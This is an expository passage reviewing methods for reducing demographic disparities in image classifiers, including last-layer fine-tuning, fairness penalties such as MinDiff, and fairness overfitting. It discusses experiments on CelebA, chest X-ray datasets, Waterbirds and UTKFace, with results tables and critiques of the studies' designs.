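Their main test used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from 65,379 patients. They used one set of networks to detect an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the central part of the chest), with sex as the sensitive attribute, and another to detect pneumonia, comparing white patients with Hispanic or Latino patients. The table shows the results for ResNet-18, where the gap is the difference in true positive rates.

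| Method | Gap by sex | Balanced accuracy | Gap by ethnicity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Random perturbation | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Bias gradient descent | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Pruning | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Reject option classification | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
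| Equalized-odds post-processing | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

Bias gradient descent removed the small gap between the sexes without lowering balanced accuracy. It was much less effective against the larger gap between ethnic groups, where only equalized-odds post-processing worked well. Random perturbation more than halved that gap but lowered balanced accuracy by eight points. Results were similar for VGG-16, an older type of image network. The gaps in the table are averages of signed values, so 0.00 means that positive and negative gaps cancelled out over the 20 splits. The gaps' standard deviations ranged from 0.03 to 0.06.

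Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor results on ethnicity. The validation set for that task had only about 1,000 images, so the methods may have overfitted it. Ethnicity may also be harder to detect from an X-ray than sex, which would favour post-processing, because that method receives each patient's ethnicity directly. They recommend retraining from scratch or post-processing when the validation set is too small and the original bias too high.

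### Last-layer fine-tuning

Mao and colleagues freeze almost the entire network. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Draw a balanced set of examples from the four groups.
4. Replace the last layer with a new one that has random starting weights.
5. Train the new layer on the balanced set, using a fairness penalty or the worst-group objective.

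The first four steps come from Kirichenko and colleagues' deep feature reweighting, which then trains the new layer on prediction loss alone. Mao and colleagues added the fairness term and named the result "fair deep feature reweighting". Their version also needs access to the training data, which the court in the earlier example would not have, because part of the balanced set comes from it.

The last layer of a ResNet-18 with 512 features and two outputs has 512 × 2 weights plus 2 constants, or 1,026 trainable parameters. The whole network has about 11 million, so this method trains fewer than one in 10,000. The developer can run each picture through the frozen layers once, store its 512 features, and train the new layer on those. Without the fairness term, this is ordinary logistic regression. The layer is small enough to allow calculations that would be impractical on the whole network.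 For example, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) inverts a large matrix of second derivatives to calculate how much weight each example should get.

A simplified network with two features shows why changing so little can help. Let *h* be 1 for blond hair and 0 otherwise, let *s* be 1 for a feminine face and 0 otherwise, and let the network predict "blond" when the score is above zero. Suppose standard training produced the last layer

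score = 4*h* + 3*s* − 4.5

A blond woman scores 2.5 and a non-blond woman −1.5, both correct, but a blond man scores −0.5, so the network gets him wrong. On a balanced set, half of the men and half of the women are blond, so *s* carries no information about hair. Retraining would push its weight towards zero and might give

score = 4*h* − 2

which classifies all four groups correctly. This works only because the representation already includes *h*.

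Mao and colleagues tested whether a real network has such a feature. They cut the hair out of CelebA training pictures, placed it on a grey background and retrained the last layer on 428 of these images. A network with 26.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures then reached 86.3% on the remaining hair-only images, so its representation clearly contains usable information about hair. However, the hair-only images leave out the face, so the test does not measure how well a retrained last layer ignores a visible face.

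### Is it the balanced set or the retraining?

Some earlier experiments had found that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the new data were as imbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using CelebA and three other datasets. They found that retraining greatly improved worst-group accuracy when the groups were better balanced in the new data than in the training data, but did not improve it when the balance was the same. Their experiments did not support their initial explanation for the earlier results, which was that the representations of training examples cluster around the average for their label, which the largest groups dominate, while those of new examples do not.

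The earlier methods improved the balance indirectly. One of them balances only the labels, so that half the examples are blond. Applied to CelebA's validation data, it would keep all 3,056 blond people and an equal number of others. This would raise the share of blond men from 0.9% to 3.0% without using the sex label.

Automatic feature reweighting, another method that Hill and colleagues examined, gives more weight to examples that the original network gets wrong. The weight is proportional to exp(−*γ* × *p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label and *γ* is a setting. With *γ* = 4, a blond man with a *p* of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as a blond woman with a *p* of 0.9. Since the network makes most of its mistakes on rare groups, this partly balances the groups without using group labels. Hill and colleagues note that deep feature reweighting, which balances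 the groups explicitly, performs best.

Balanced data therefore accounts for much of the improvement in fairness from last-layer fine-tuning, even without a fairness penalty. To separate the two effects, Mao and colleagues also tested last-layer training with only the balanced set, with only the penalty, and with neither. They found that combining the two was the fairest but reduced accuracy somewhat.

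Last-layer retraining needs fewer sensitive-attribute labels as well as less computing time. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50 on CelebA, taking the figures for established methods from Kirichenko and colleagues. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, reached 88.3% with sensitive-attribute labels for the validation data only. Training the whole network with a worst-group objective reached 88.9% but also needed those labels for the training data.

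### Adjustments without retraining

Some methods do even less than retrain the last layer. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes two for deepfake detectors, which try to tell faked images from real ones. Fair-FLIP keeps the trained last layer and multiplies each of its weights by

1 + *α* − (variation of the feature between demographic groups)

where the variation is on a normalised scale and *α* is a setting. If *α* is 0.5, a feature with no variation between groups gets 1.5 times its old weight, and one with a variation of 1 gets half. The paper states that this requires no demographic labels, but the developer needs a small labelled set to measure the variation. Bias Pruning with Fair Activations leaves all the weights alone and suppresses biased features while the detector is running.

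The method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* needs no group labels and does not change the model's weights. It raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 43.4% to 53.8%, far below the 88.3% from retraining the last layer on balanced data.

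## Why can fairness achieved in training disappear on new data?

Constrained training and fairness fine-tuning both reduce a disparity on the developer's data, but the disparity can return on new data, a problem known as fairness overfitting. Part of the problem is ordinary overfitting, which occurred on the worst-performing group in Sagawa and colleagues' network. A fairness penalty can also vanish when a network fits its training data almost perfectly.

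### How the penalty vanishes

Suppose a network classifies every picture in the CelebA training set correctly. It misses no blond men or women, and it labels nobody blond by mistake. The equalized-odds difference and the accuracy-equality difference are both zero on the training set, even if the network does badly on new pictures of blond men.

The smooth substitutes also fall to almost zero. When the network gives every blond person a probability close to 1, the mean loss is close to zero for both sexes, so the difference between them is too. The score distributions that MinDiff compares are almost identical. The gradients also shrink, because for the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to a picture's raw score is the predicted probability minus the label. A blond man with a probability of 0.46 contributes a gradient of size 0.54, while one with a probability of 0.999 contributes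 0.001. The developer would have to raise the penalty weight more than 500-fold to compensate.

Veldanda and colleagues observed this when they trained networks on CelebA with MinDiff. A large network had fitted the training data after about 20,000 of 48,000 steps, and at the same point the gap in miss rates between blond men and blond women reached zero on that data. In a small network the gap stayed above zero, so MinDiff's penalty kept influencing the weights. They call the large network's result an "illusion of fairness".

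The penalty does affect the network earlier in training, while the network still makes mistakes. But the network can bring the penalty to zero either by learning what blond hair looks like on men or by memorising the 1,387 training pictures of blond men, and only the first helps with new pictures.

A demographic parity penalty can remain even when a network fits the training data perfectly, because demographic parity ignores the true labels. A perfect fit to the CelebA training set still leaves a gap of about 0.22 between the shares of men and women predicted to be blond, so the penalty stays large. If equal shares of men and women were blond, a perfect fit would bring this penalty to zero as well. Even a penalty that stays active on the training data can fail to reduce the gap on new data.

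### A test on chest X-rays

Cherepanova and colleagues tested several penalties on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They used the 223,413 images that came with the patient's sex and age, 80% for training and 20% for validation, and tested on a separate set of 234 images that radiologists had labelled. Their model, a DenseNet-121 image network pretrained on ImageNet, predicted five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

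They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the gap in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions. The disparate-impact penalty targets the ratio of men's and women's positive prediction rates.

| Method | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
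|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate-impact penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Worst-group objective | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| Equal-loss penalty on validation data | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalized-odds penalty on validation data | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
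| Disparate-impact penalty on validation data | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

The networks clearly overfitted: under standard training, the average AUC for men was 0.950 on the training images and 0.753 on the validation images. Without any penalty, the gap between the sexes on the training images was only 0.002, so the penalties had almost nothing to correct. On the test images, the gap was nearly twice as large with the equalized-odds penalty as with standard training. Only the equal-loss penalty reduced the gap, but it widened the gaps between age groups for one condition that Cherepanova and colleagues examined closely.

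However, the test set, with about 129 men and 105 women, is too small for most of these comparisons. If a quarter of them have each condition and the true AUC is 0.85 for both sexes, the gap for one condition has a standard error of about 0.07 by a standard approximation. The average gap would then be about 0.05 even with no real disparity, which is roughly what standard training showed. Testing every method on the same images removes some of this noise, but probably not enough to make a difference of 0.04 convincing.

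The results also depend on the penalty weight. The 0.087 for equalized odds comes from a weight of 1,000, and a weight of 100 gave 0.062. For equal loss, the 0.028 comes from a weight of 100, and a weight of 1,000 gave 0.069, which is worse than standard training.

The gaps barely changed on the validation set, which is far larger, at about 44,700 images. They ranged from 0.005 to 0.011, compared with 0.007 for standard training. This is decent evidence that the penalties did very little, but weak evidence that they did harm, and the 0.007 gap left little room for improvement. Cherepanova and colleagues describe the split as random, but they list 61% men in the training set and 53% in the validation set, a difference far too large to arise by chance with this many images.

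Applying the penalty to held-out data should stop it from vanishing, because the network still makes mistakes there. In all three tests of this approach (the last three rows of the table), the average test gap was larger than under standard training, which Cherepanova and colleagues attribute to overfitting the penalty on the validation images. But the AUC gap also rose slightly on the validation images themselves, where the penalty was applied, so they conclude that the penalties are bad proxies for the AUC gap. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every woman's score would change the loss on women but not their AUC. The results therefore reflect both the penalty's failure to generalise and the fact that it targets the wrong quantity.

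### New photographs and new people

The same researchers' face-recognition experiments are more convincing. The network identifies a person by turning each photograph into a vector of features and finding the known photograph whose vector is closest. It was trained on CelebA photographs of 9,177 people. The validation set contained other photographs of the same people, and the test set contained photographs of 1,000 people who were not in the training data.

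With standard training, a ResNet-18 identified 97.7% of the men's training pictures and 94.7% of the women's. On the test set, it identified 93.2% and 88.6%, a gap of 4.6 percentage points. An equal-loss penalty with a weight of 0.5 nearly closed the training gap, with accuracy of 79.7% for men and 80.2% for women, but reduced the test gap only to 4.3 points. A weight of 1 reduced the test gap to 4.0 points and cut training accuracy to about a third. With a weight of 3, the network could no longer identify any of its training pictures.

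In this case, the penalty was still strong enough to lower the network's training accuracy by more than 14 points, but the equality it produced did not hold for new people. So a vanishing penalty is not the only cause of fairness overfitting.

Holding out 10% of the training images for the penalty did not solve the problem either. Cherepanova and colleagues write that test fairness deteriorated in every case where they used held-out data, but their results are more mixed. The test gap fell from 4.8 to 4.3 points with a weight of 0.5 and rose to 6.0 with a weight of 1.

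Training often requires a face-recognition network to match each picture to its own person better than to anyone else by a set margin. Cherepanova and colleagues also tried raising this margin for women from 0.35 to 0.75, while leaving it at 0.35 for men, so that the network would separate women's faces more sharply. The table gives the accuracies for ResNet-152, a larger network.

| Data | Margin for women | Men | Women | Gap |
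|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of known people | 0.35 | 89.0% | 82.7% | 6.3 |
| New photographs of known people | 0.75 | 87.5% | 86.1% | 1.4 |
| New people | 0.35 | 94.9% | 90.7% | 4.2 |
| New people | 0.75 | 93.8% | 85.7% | 8.1 |

The larger margin nearly eliminated the gap for people in the training set but nearly doubled it for everyone else. This happened because the network became better at recognising the women it was trained on but worse at recognising women it had not seen. The average angle between a picture's features and that woman's own average shrank from 35.6 to 27.5 degrees for women in the training set, which made each woman's pictures easier to group together, but grew from 48.3 to 50.0 degrees for new women. The ResNet-18 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

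A developer who checked only the validation photographs would have thought the method worked. CelebA's recommended split by celebrity prevents this mistake in the hair-colour task.

A much cruder method did narrow the gap on new people. When Cherepanova and colleagues randomly swapped 30% of the men's training labels with those of other men, the ResNet-18's test accuracy gap between men and women fell from 4.6 to 3.0 points, because women's accuracy rose by 0.8 points and men's fell by the same amount. On CheXpert, flipping labels gave erratic results and lower AUCs.

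### Varying the size of the network

If the penalty vanishes when a network fits its training data perfectly, it should still work in networks too small to do so. Veldanda and colleagues tested this by training networks of different widths with MinDiff, repeating each experiment ten times.

One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is treated as the sensitive attribute. Most waterbirds appear on water, so the few on land are a rare group, like the blond men in CelebA. A pretrained ResNet-18 turned each picture into features, a fixed random layer converted these into between 10 and 10,000 new features, and only a final linear classifier was trained. The classifier could fit all 4,795 training pictures once it had about 400 features. With fewer features, a stronger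 MinDiff penalty substantially reduced the gap in miss rates, but with more, the penalty had no effect on either the gap or the error rate.

This result matters for fine-tuning because training the Waterbirds classifier is a form of last-layer training. Freezing the representation does not keep a fairness penalty effective if the trainable layer can still fit all its training data. The balanced set that Mao and colleagues use carries this risk because it consists mostly of pictures the network has already fitted.

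Veldanda and colleagues varied the number of channels in a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA. Networks with 11 or more channels in the first block could fit all the training data. The table shows the percentage-point gap in miss rates between blond men and blond women on test pictures, with the largest penalty weight they tried.

| Width | Can fit all training data | Standard training | MinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
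| 5 | No | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 7 | No | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| 9 | No | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 13 | Yes | 42.8 | 43.1 |
| 19 | Yes | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 64 | Yes | 42.5 | 41.6 |

The pattern fits the explanation, but less well than on Waterbirds. Only the smallest network improved by more than five points, and the 95% confidence interval on its MinDiff result was about six points either way. Even where MinDiff worked on this task, its effect was weak, since a gap of 37 points is still very large.

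### Keeping the penalty active

The main reply to these pessimistic results is that developers can stop a large network from fitting its training data perfectly. Veldanda and colleagues combined MinDiff with three standard ways of doing so:

- **Early stopping** ends training when the loss on validation data begins to rise.
- **Weight decay** adds a penalty on the size of the network's weights, which discourages the extreme values that help it memorise examples.
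- **Flooding** keeps the average prediction loss from falling below a chosen level *b*.

Flooding replaces the prediction loss *L* with |*L* − *b*| + *b*. If *b* is 0.1 and *L* drops to 0.04, the new loss is 0.16, and reducing *L* further would increase the new loss. Training then pushes *L* back up towards 0.1. Some training errors or near-errors remain, so the fairness penalty still has something to measure.

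For these combinations, Veldanda and colleagues chose separate thresholds for men and women to keep the gap in miss rates within 10 percentage points, and then measured the overall test error. They did not report the raw gaps. The next table gives the test error on CelebA.

| Method | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
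| MinDiff, weight decay of 0.001 | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff, weight decay of 0.1 | 6.15% | 5.82% | 6.57% |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.05 | 6.28% | 6.30% | 5.49% |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.1 | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

In the widest network, adding early stopping or flooding to MinDiff cut the error by more than a fifth, to below the 4.99% error of standard training with no limit on the gap. Neither method helped much in the smallest network, which could not fit the training data anyway.

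However, the results depend on the stopping rule, the dataset and the network size. Stopping when the total loss rose, rather than when the prediction loss rose, left the widest network with an error of 6.80%. Flooding did best on CelebA but helped only a little on Waterbirds, where early stopping and weight decay worked better. Smaller batches helped only for networks close to the smallest size that could fit the data.

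It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from MinDiff, because the comparison does not include early stopping or flooding without the penalty. With early stopping, raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced the widest network's error from 5.45% to 4.70%, which suggests that the penalty did contribute. With flooding at 0.1, the same change reduced the error only from 4.80% to 4.67%, so flooding alone may explain most of the improvement in that case. Achieving the reported results also requires knowing each person's sex at prediction time, because the measure uses a separate threshold for each sex.

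The worst-group objective also needs regularization. According to Veldanda and colleagues, Sagawa and colleagues found that it failed when the training loss reached zero, so they used weight decay and early stopping to make it work.

The fairness layer of Troxell and colleagues imposes the constraint on new predictions as well as during training, so it does not have to rely on fairness carrying over to new data.

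### Models that did not overfit

Fairness often carries over to new data when a model is small and has plenty of training data. *Equal Improvability* (2022) proposes a metric for decisions such as lending, where rejected people may try again. It compares the share of rejected applicants in each demographic group who could be accepted after a limited improvement, such as more education. The paper tested three penalties for this metric on census records of 195,665 people in California, with sex as the sensitive attribute. With logistic regression, the disparity on test data fell from 0.031 to 0.008 or less, while the error rate rose from 18.4% to at most 20.0%. A network with only four hidden units gave similar results.

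The paper also tests the warning from Cherepanova and colleagues on a network with five layers of 200 units, trained on 800 German credit records. It reports no overfitting, but the disparity was higher on the test data than on the training data. It rose from 0.018 to 0.049 with one penalty and from 0.015 to 0.047 with another. Some of this increase may be chance, because the test set had only 200 people and the results varied by about 0.025 between runs.

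This experiment could not have shown a vanishing penalty. The network still misclassified about 13% of its training examples, and even a perfect fit would not have forced the metric to zero, because the metric uses predictions rather than true labels. The experiment does show that a network with enough weights to memorise its training data may not do so.

### How group size limits what carries over

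Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, give a mathematical limit on fairness overfitting. They define it as the expected disparity on new data minus the disparity on the training data. In its simplest form, with the group sizes treated as fixed, their bound for demographic parity is

overfitting ≤ √(*n*/2 × *I*) × (1/(*n*₀ + 2) + 1/(*n*₁ + 2))

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the sizes of the two demographic groups. Adding 2 avoids division by zero if a group is empty. *I* is the mutual information between the trained weights and the training inputs, including the sensitive attribute. It measures how much information the weights contain about the particular training examples, so a model that memorises them has a high *I*.

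The last factor is larger when the groups are imbalanced. With 500 people in each group, it is 1/502 + 1/502 = 0.0040. With 50 in one group and 950 in the other, it is 1/52 + 1/952 = 0.0203, about five times as large. If *I* is 1, the bound is 0.09 for the balanced data and 0.45 for the imbalanced data, although both have 1,000 examples.

Equalized odds needs enough examples with each combination of label and sensitive attribute, so its bound depends on the smallest of the four groups:

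overfitting ≤ √(2*n* × *I*) / (size of smallest group + 2)

In this formula, *I* also covers the labels. For the CelebA training set, where the smallest group is the 1,387 blond men, the equalized-odds bound is 0.41 × √*I*. The demographic parity bound is only 0.007 × √*I*, because the data contain many men and many women. For a balanced set of 6,276 pictures, the equalized-odds bound would be 0.07 × √*I*. The balanced set could therefore give an equalized-odds bound almost six times tighter with less than 4% as much data, provided that *I* stayed the same. In principle, this favours balanced fine-tuning, but only if the examples are fresh.

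These are upper limits rather than predictions, and if a network memorises its data, *I* may be so large that the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. Laakom and colleagues acknowledge this and derive tighter bounds based on the model's outputs instead of its weights. In their tests on COMPAS and Adult, these bounds closely followed the measured overfitting.

The COMPAS experiments also confirm that demographic parity can overfit. Standard training and three demographic parity penalties all left a larger gap on new data than on training data, especially when there were few examples. Compared with standard training, some penalties slightly reduced the difference between the two gaps, and others made it up to twice as large.

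Laakom and colleagues then drew half of every training batch from each demographic group. With 2,500 training examples and sex as the sensitive attribute, this reduced one penalty's test gap from 0.026 to 0.003 and another's from 0.098 to 0.008. A third penalty's gap barely fell, from 0.136 to 0.126. They present these results as support for the theory, but balancing the batches leaves *n*₀ and *n*₁ unchanged, so the bound does not directly predict the improvement. A simpler explanation is that balanced batches give a less noisy estimate of the penalty.

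Two papers from 2026 extend this kind of theory. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, start from a bound that adds a separate margin of uncertainty for each demographic group to the measured gap. For a group of *m* people, the margin is

√((*K* + ln(4√*m*/*δ*)) / 2*m*)

where *K* measures how far training moved the model from a starting point chosen before seeing the data, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With *K* = 5 and *δ* = 0.05, two groups of 500 give a total margin of 0.22, and groups of 50 and 950 give 0.42. Bastian and colleagues derive tighter bounds for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal true positive rates. A training program can minimise these bounds directly, so the finished model comes with a guarantee about its fairness on new data from the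 same population.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) studies developers who use the same data repeatedly. It shows that for a measured demographic parity gap to carry over to the population, the model must reveal only a limited amount about the sensitive attribute and also depend only to a limited extent on the rest of the training inputs. Every update, choice of checkpoint or decision to stop that reuses the data adds to this dependence. A developer who uses early stopping to keep a penalty active, and then picks the fairest of many checkpoints on the same data, should therefore expect the measured gap to be less reliable.

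## How do accuracy and disparity hold up across training, balanced and test data?

Last-layer fine-tuning adjusts only about 1,000 weights, so it should be less prone to fairness overfitting than training a whole network. Mao and colleagues presented the most direct test of this at a 2023 ICML workshop. They used a ResNet-18 on two collections of face photographs, with sex as the sensitive attribute. On CelebA the network predicted blond hair, and on UTKFace it predicted whether a person was 35 or younger.

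The table shows equalized-odds differences and test accuracy, averaged over twenty runs. "Imbalanced" means the last layer was retrained on the ordinary validation data.

| Method | CelebA, "train" | CelebA, test | CelebA, test accuracy | UTKFace, "train" | UTKFace, test | UTKFace, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.914 | 0.002 | 0.141 | 0.804 |
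| Last layer, imbalanced | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.913 | 0.126 | 0.152 | 0.793 |
| Last layer, balanced | 0.100 | 0.207 | 0.908 | 0.069 | 0.104 | 0.797 |
| Last layer, imbalanced, penalty | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.901 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.793 |
| Last layer, balanced, penalty | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.892 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.781 |

On CelebA, constrained training appeared perfectly fair on the training data but had a gap of almost 50 percentage points on the test data. Last-layer fine-tuning with a balanced set and a penalty cut the test gap by nearly four-fifths, but its accuracy was 2.2 points lower. Mao and colleagues report "weighted accuracy" but do not define the weights.

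The approaches were closer on UTKFace, probably because it has no very rare group. Its smallest group, women over 35, makes up 13% of the training data, while blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's. The best last-layer method still had a much smaller test gap than constrained training, but retraining the last layer on imbalanced data was slightly worse than constrained training. The constrained network overfitted badly on UTKFace too, with accuracy falling from 0.998 to 0.804, but the drop was spread more evenly across the four groups.

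Mao and colleagues repeated the comparison for two other metrics, each time training with the matching penalty or objective. These are the test results:

| Method | CelebA, accuracy-equality difference | CelebA, worst-group accuracy | UTKFace, accuracy-equality difference | UTKFace, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training | 0.049 | 39.3% | 0.037 | 71.0% |
| Last layer, imbalanced | 0.043 | 59.8% | 0.029 | 68.9% |
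| Last layer, balanced | 0.020 | 73.2% | 0.026 | 72.7% |
| Last layer, imbalanced, penalty | 0.009 | 71.7% | 0.028 | 72.6% |
| Last layer, balanced, penalty | 0.003 | 80.3% | 0.011 | 74.5% |

On CelebA, the best last-layer method had twice the worst-group accuracy of constrained training. On UTKFace, its worst-group accuracy was only 3.5 points higher and its weighted accuracy was 2.6 points lower, so neither approach clearly won on accuracy.

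### Which pictures the "train" columns cover

For constrained training, "train" presumably means the ordinary training set. Mao and colleagues do not say what it means for the last-layer methods, but another of their experiments strongly suggests that it means whatever data they used to fit the last layer. They took a network trained only on ImageNet, froze its representation and fitted a new last layer to CelebA. With imbalanced data, the equalized-odds difference was 0.252 in the "train" column and 0.412 on the test set. The two numbers should be about the same if "train" meant pictures that neither the representation nor the last layer had learned from.

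On that reading, the CelebA "train" columns describe three different collections:

- 162,770 imbalanced training pictures for constrained training
- 19,867 imbalanced validation pictures for last-layer retraining without balancing
- 6,276 balanced pictures for the two methods that use the balanced set

The rises from 0.000 to 0.499 and from 0.031 to 0.107 therefore start from values measured on different data, and comparing their sizes is of little use for judging which method overfits more. The test columns are comparable because every method is tested on the same pictures.

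The balanced CelebA set is no substitute for new data either, since the network had already trained on 88% of its blond men. The balanced UTKFace set also reuses training images. Of its 2,477 women over 35, 1,858 came from the training set and 619 from the validation set. With balancing alone, the equalized-odds difference on CelebA doubled from 0.100 on the balanced set to 0.207 on the test set. It rose less, from 0.070 to 0.114, when the representation came from ImageNet and had not been trained on any of the balanced pictures.

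Mao and colleagues chose the learning rate, number of passes and penalty weight that gave the highest value of accuracy minus disparity. They write that they tuned these settings on a separate validation dataset, but the balanced set already contained all of the validation set's blond men, so no unused blond men remained outside the test set. If they tuned on pictures the model had already been fitted to, the settings may be poor, but the test results are still valid. If they tuned on the test set, its results would overstate performance.

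### Balancing, the penalty and the frozen layers

Comparing the four last-layer methods separates the effect of balancing from the effect of the penalty. The next table shows how much each reduced the test equalized-odds difference, compared with retraining on imbalanced data without a penalty.

| Data and source of the representation | Balancing only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, trained on CelebA | 0.120 | 0.174 | 0.220 |
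| CelebA, trained on ImageNet only | 0.298 | 0.110 | 0.350 |
| UTKFace, trained on UTKFace | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.126 |
| UTKFace, trained on ImageNet only | 0.058 | −0.012 | 0.152 |

In the main CelebA experiment, the penalty helped more than balancing, and their effects overlapped. In the other three experiments, balancing helped more. Reusing training pictures in the balanced set may explain the difference. When the network has already learned from most of the blond men in that set, they are easier to classify than new ones, so the last layer receives too little correction.

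The penalty had almost no effect on the imbalanced UTKFace data but helped considerably on the balanced set. We would expect this if the code used the misprinted formula, which measures equalized odds properly only on balanced data. However, this explanation fits less well with the main CelebA experiment, where the penalty alone gave a good result.

With balancing and a penalty, the ImageNet representation gave the lowest CelebA test gap, 0.062, but its accuracy was 0.841, five points below the corresponding method with a CelebA-trained representation. Training on CelebA therefore made the features more useful for the task but possibly also more dependent on the link between sex and hair colour.

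Some of the advantage over constrained training appeared without either ingredient. Retraining the last layer on imbalanced validation data gave a test gap of 0.327, compared with 0.499 for constrained training. The retrained network's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 26.8% for the standard network in the hair-only experiment. These results are surprising because blond men make up 0.92% of the validation set, almost the same share as in the training set.

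Hill and colleagues found no such improvement without a trade-off when the balance between groups stayed the same. The results may differ because the objectives printed by Mao and colleagues use a weighted prediction loss. If the weights compensated for the scarcity of blond people, the retraining would have partly balanced the groups even without a balanced set.

Hill and colleagues tested the role of balance more directly. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of that of the majority groups, both in the data for training the network and in the data for retraining its last layer, while keeping the total amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they also gave the standard networks the held-out data that the other networks used for retraining.

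Worst-group accuracy fell when the retraining data was less balanced than the original training data. Retraining only the last layer gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training a whole network on equally balanced data.

The match was very close on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, with average correlations above 0.9. It was looser on CelebA, where correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 depending on the balance of the retraining data. Each result comes from only three runs, but Hill and colleagues found the same overall pattern with a Swin Transformer, a different type of image network.

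These experiments did not include fairness penalties or measure equalized odds, but they matter here because Mao and colleagues gave balanced data only to the last-layer methods.

In their hair-only experiment, Mao and colleagues also trained a whole network on a balanced sample of the training data, without a fairness penalty. Its worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test set was 78.9%, compared with 80.3% for their best last-layer method and 39.3% for constrained training. But its average accuracy was only 83.5%, compared with 94.6% for the standard network. A balanced sample can contain at most 5,548 pictures, so the network had to learn its whole representation from about 3% of the training data.

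This is the best argument for the last-layer approach. It trains the representation on all 162,770 pictures and needs balanced data only for the final 1,000 or so weights. Developers could instead keep all the data and balance it by showing rare examples more often or giving them more weight. But Hill and colleagues found that both methods could make worst-group accuracy collapse during whole-network training on CelebA. Discarding surplus examples from the larger groups avoided the collapse, and was also the best way to balance the data for last-layer retraining on CelebA.

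Exact balance is not always ideal. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

### Was the constrained network a fair opponent?

The constrained network trained on imbalanced data until it fitted that data perfectly, and by then its penalty had vanished. Mao and colleagues used weight decay of 0.0005, but nothing in their results suggests that they also used early stopping or flooding, which can keep a penalty active. They list the settings they chose for every last-layer method but not for constrained training. Their main tables also leave out standard training, so it is unclear how much the constraint helped.

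The last-layer methods may have started from a less overfitted network. The last layer reached 91.3% accuracy on the balanced set it was retrained on. If the original network had memorised its training pictures as thoroughly as the constrained network did, a new last layer should have classified nearly all of them correctly. Standard training may have stopped earlier, in which case some of the difference attributed to freezing the representation comes from the length of training.

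Better regularisation can nearly eliminate the difference in worst-group accuracy between whole-network training and last-layer retraining. In the ResNet-50 results for CelebA discussed earlier, whole-network training with a worst-group objective came within a point of last-layer retraining, whereas Mao and colleagues found 39.3% and 80.3%, respectively. The networks differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but it is hard to attribute a 41-point gap to constrained training in general.

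*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) treated the competing methods more equally, searching separately for the best optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and method-specific settings for each method on each of seven image datasets. The study took more than 10,000 A100 GPU hours. It included GapReg, a form of constrained training that penalises disparities directly, and deep feature reweighting, the last-layer method that Mao and colleagues built on.

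The table shows results for three of the datasets, averaged over five runs. A higher equalized-odds score means a fairer outcome. The CelebA task is to predict wavy hair, and HAM10000 is a collection of skin-lesion images with age as the sensitive attribute. Performance is AUC for HAM10000 and accuracy for the others.

| Dataset | Measure | Standard training | GapReg | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
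| CelebA | Equalized-odds score | 81.9 | 93.9 | 81.8 |
| CelebA | Performance | 86.6 | 85.6 | 86.6 |
| HAM10000 | Equalized-odds score | 86.8 | 98.2 | 91.3 |
| HAM10000 | Performance | 88.4 | 85.0 | 87.1 |
| Waterbirds | Equalized-odds score | 66.5 | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Waterbirds | Performance | 85.6 | 86.5 | 89.8 |

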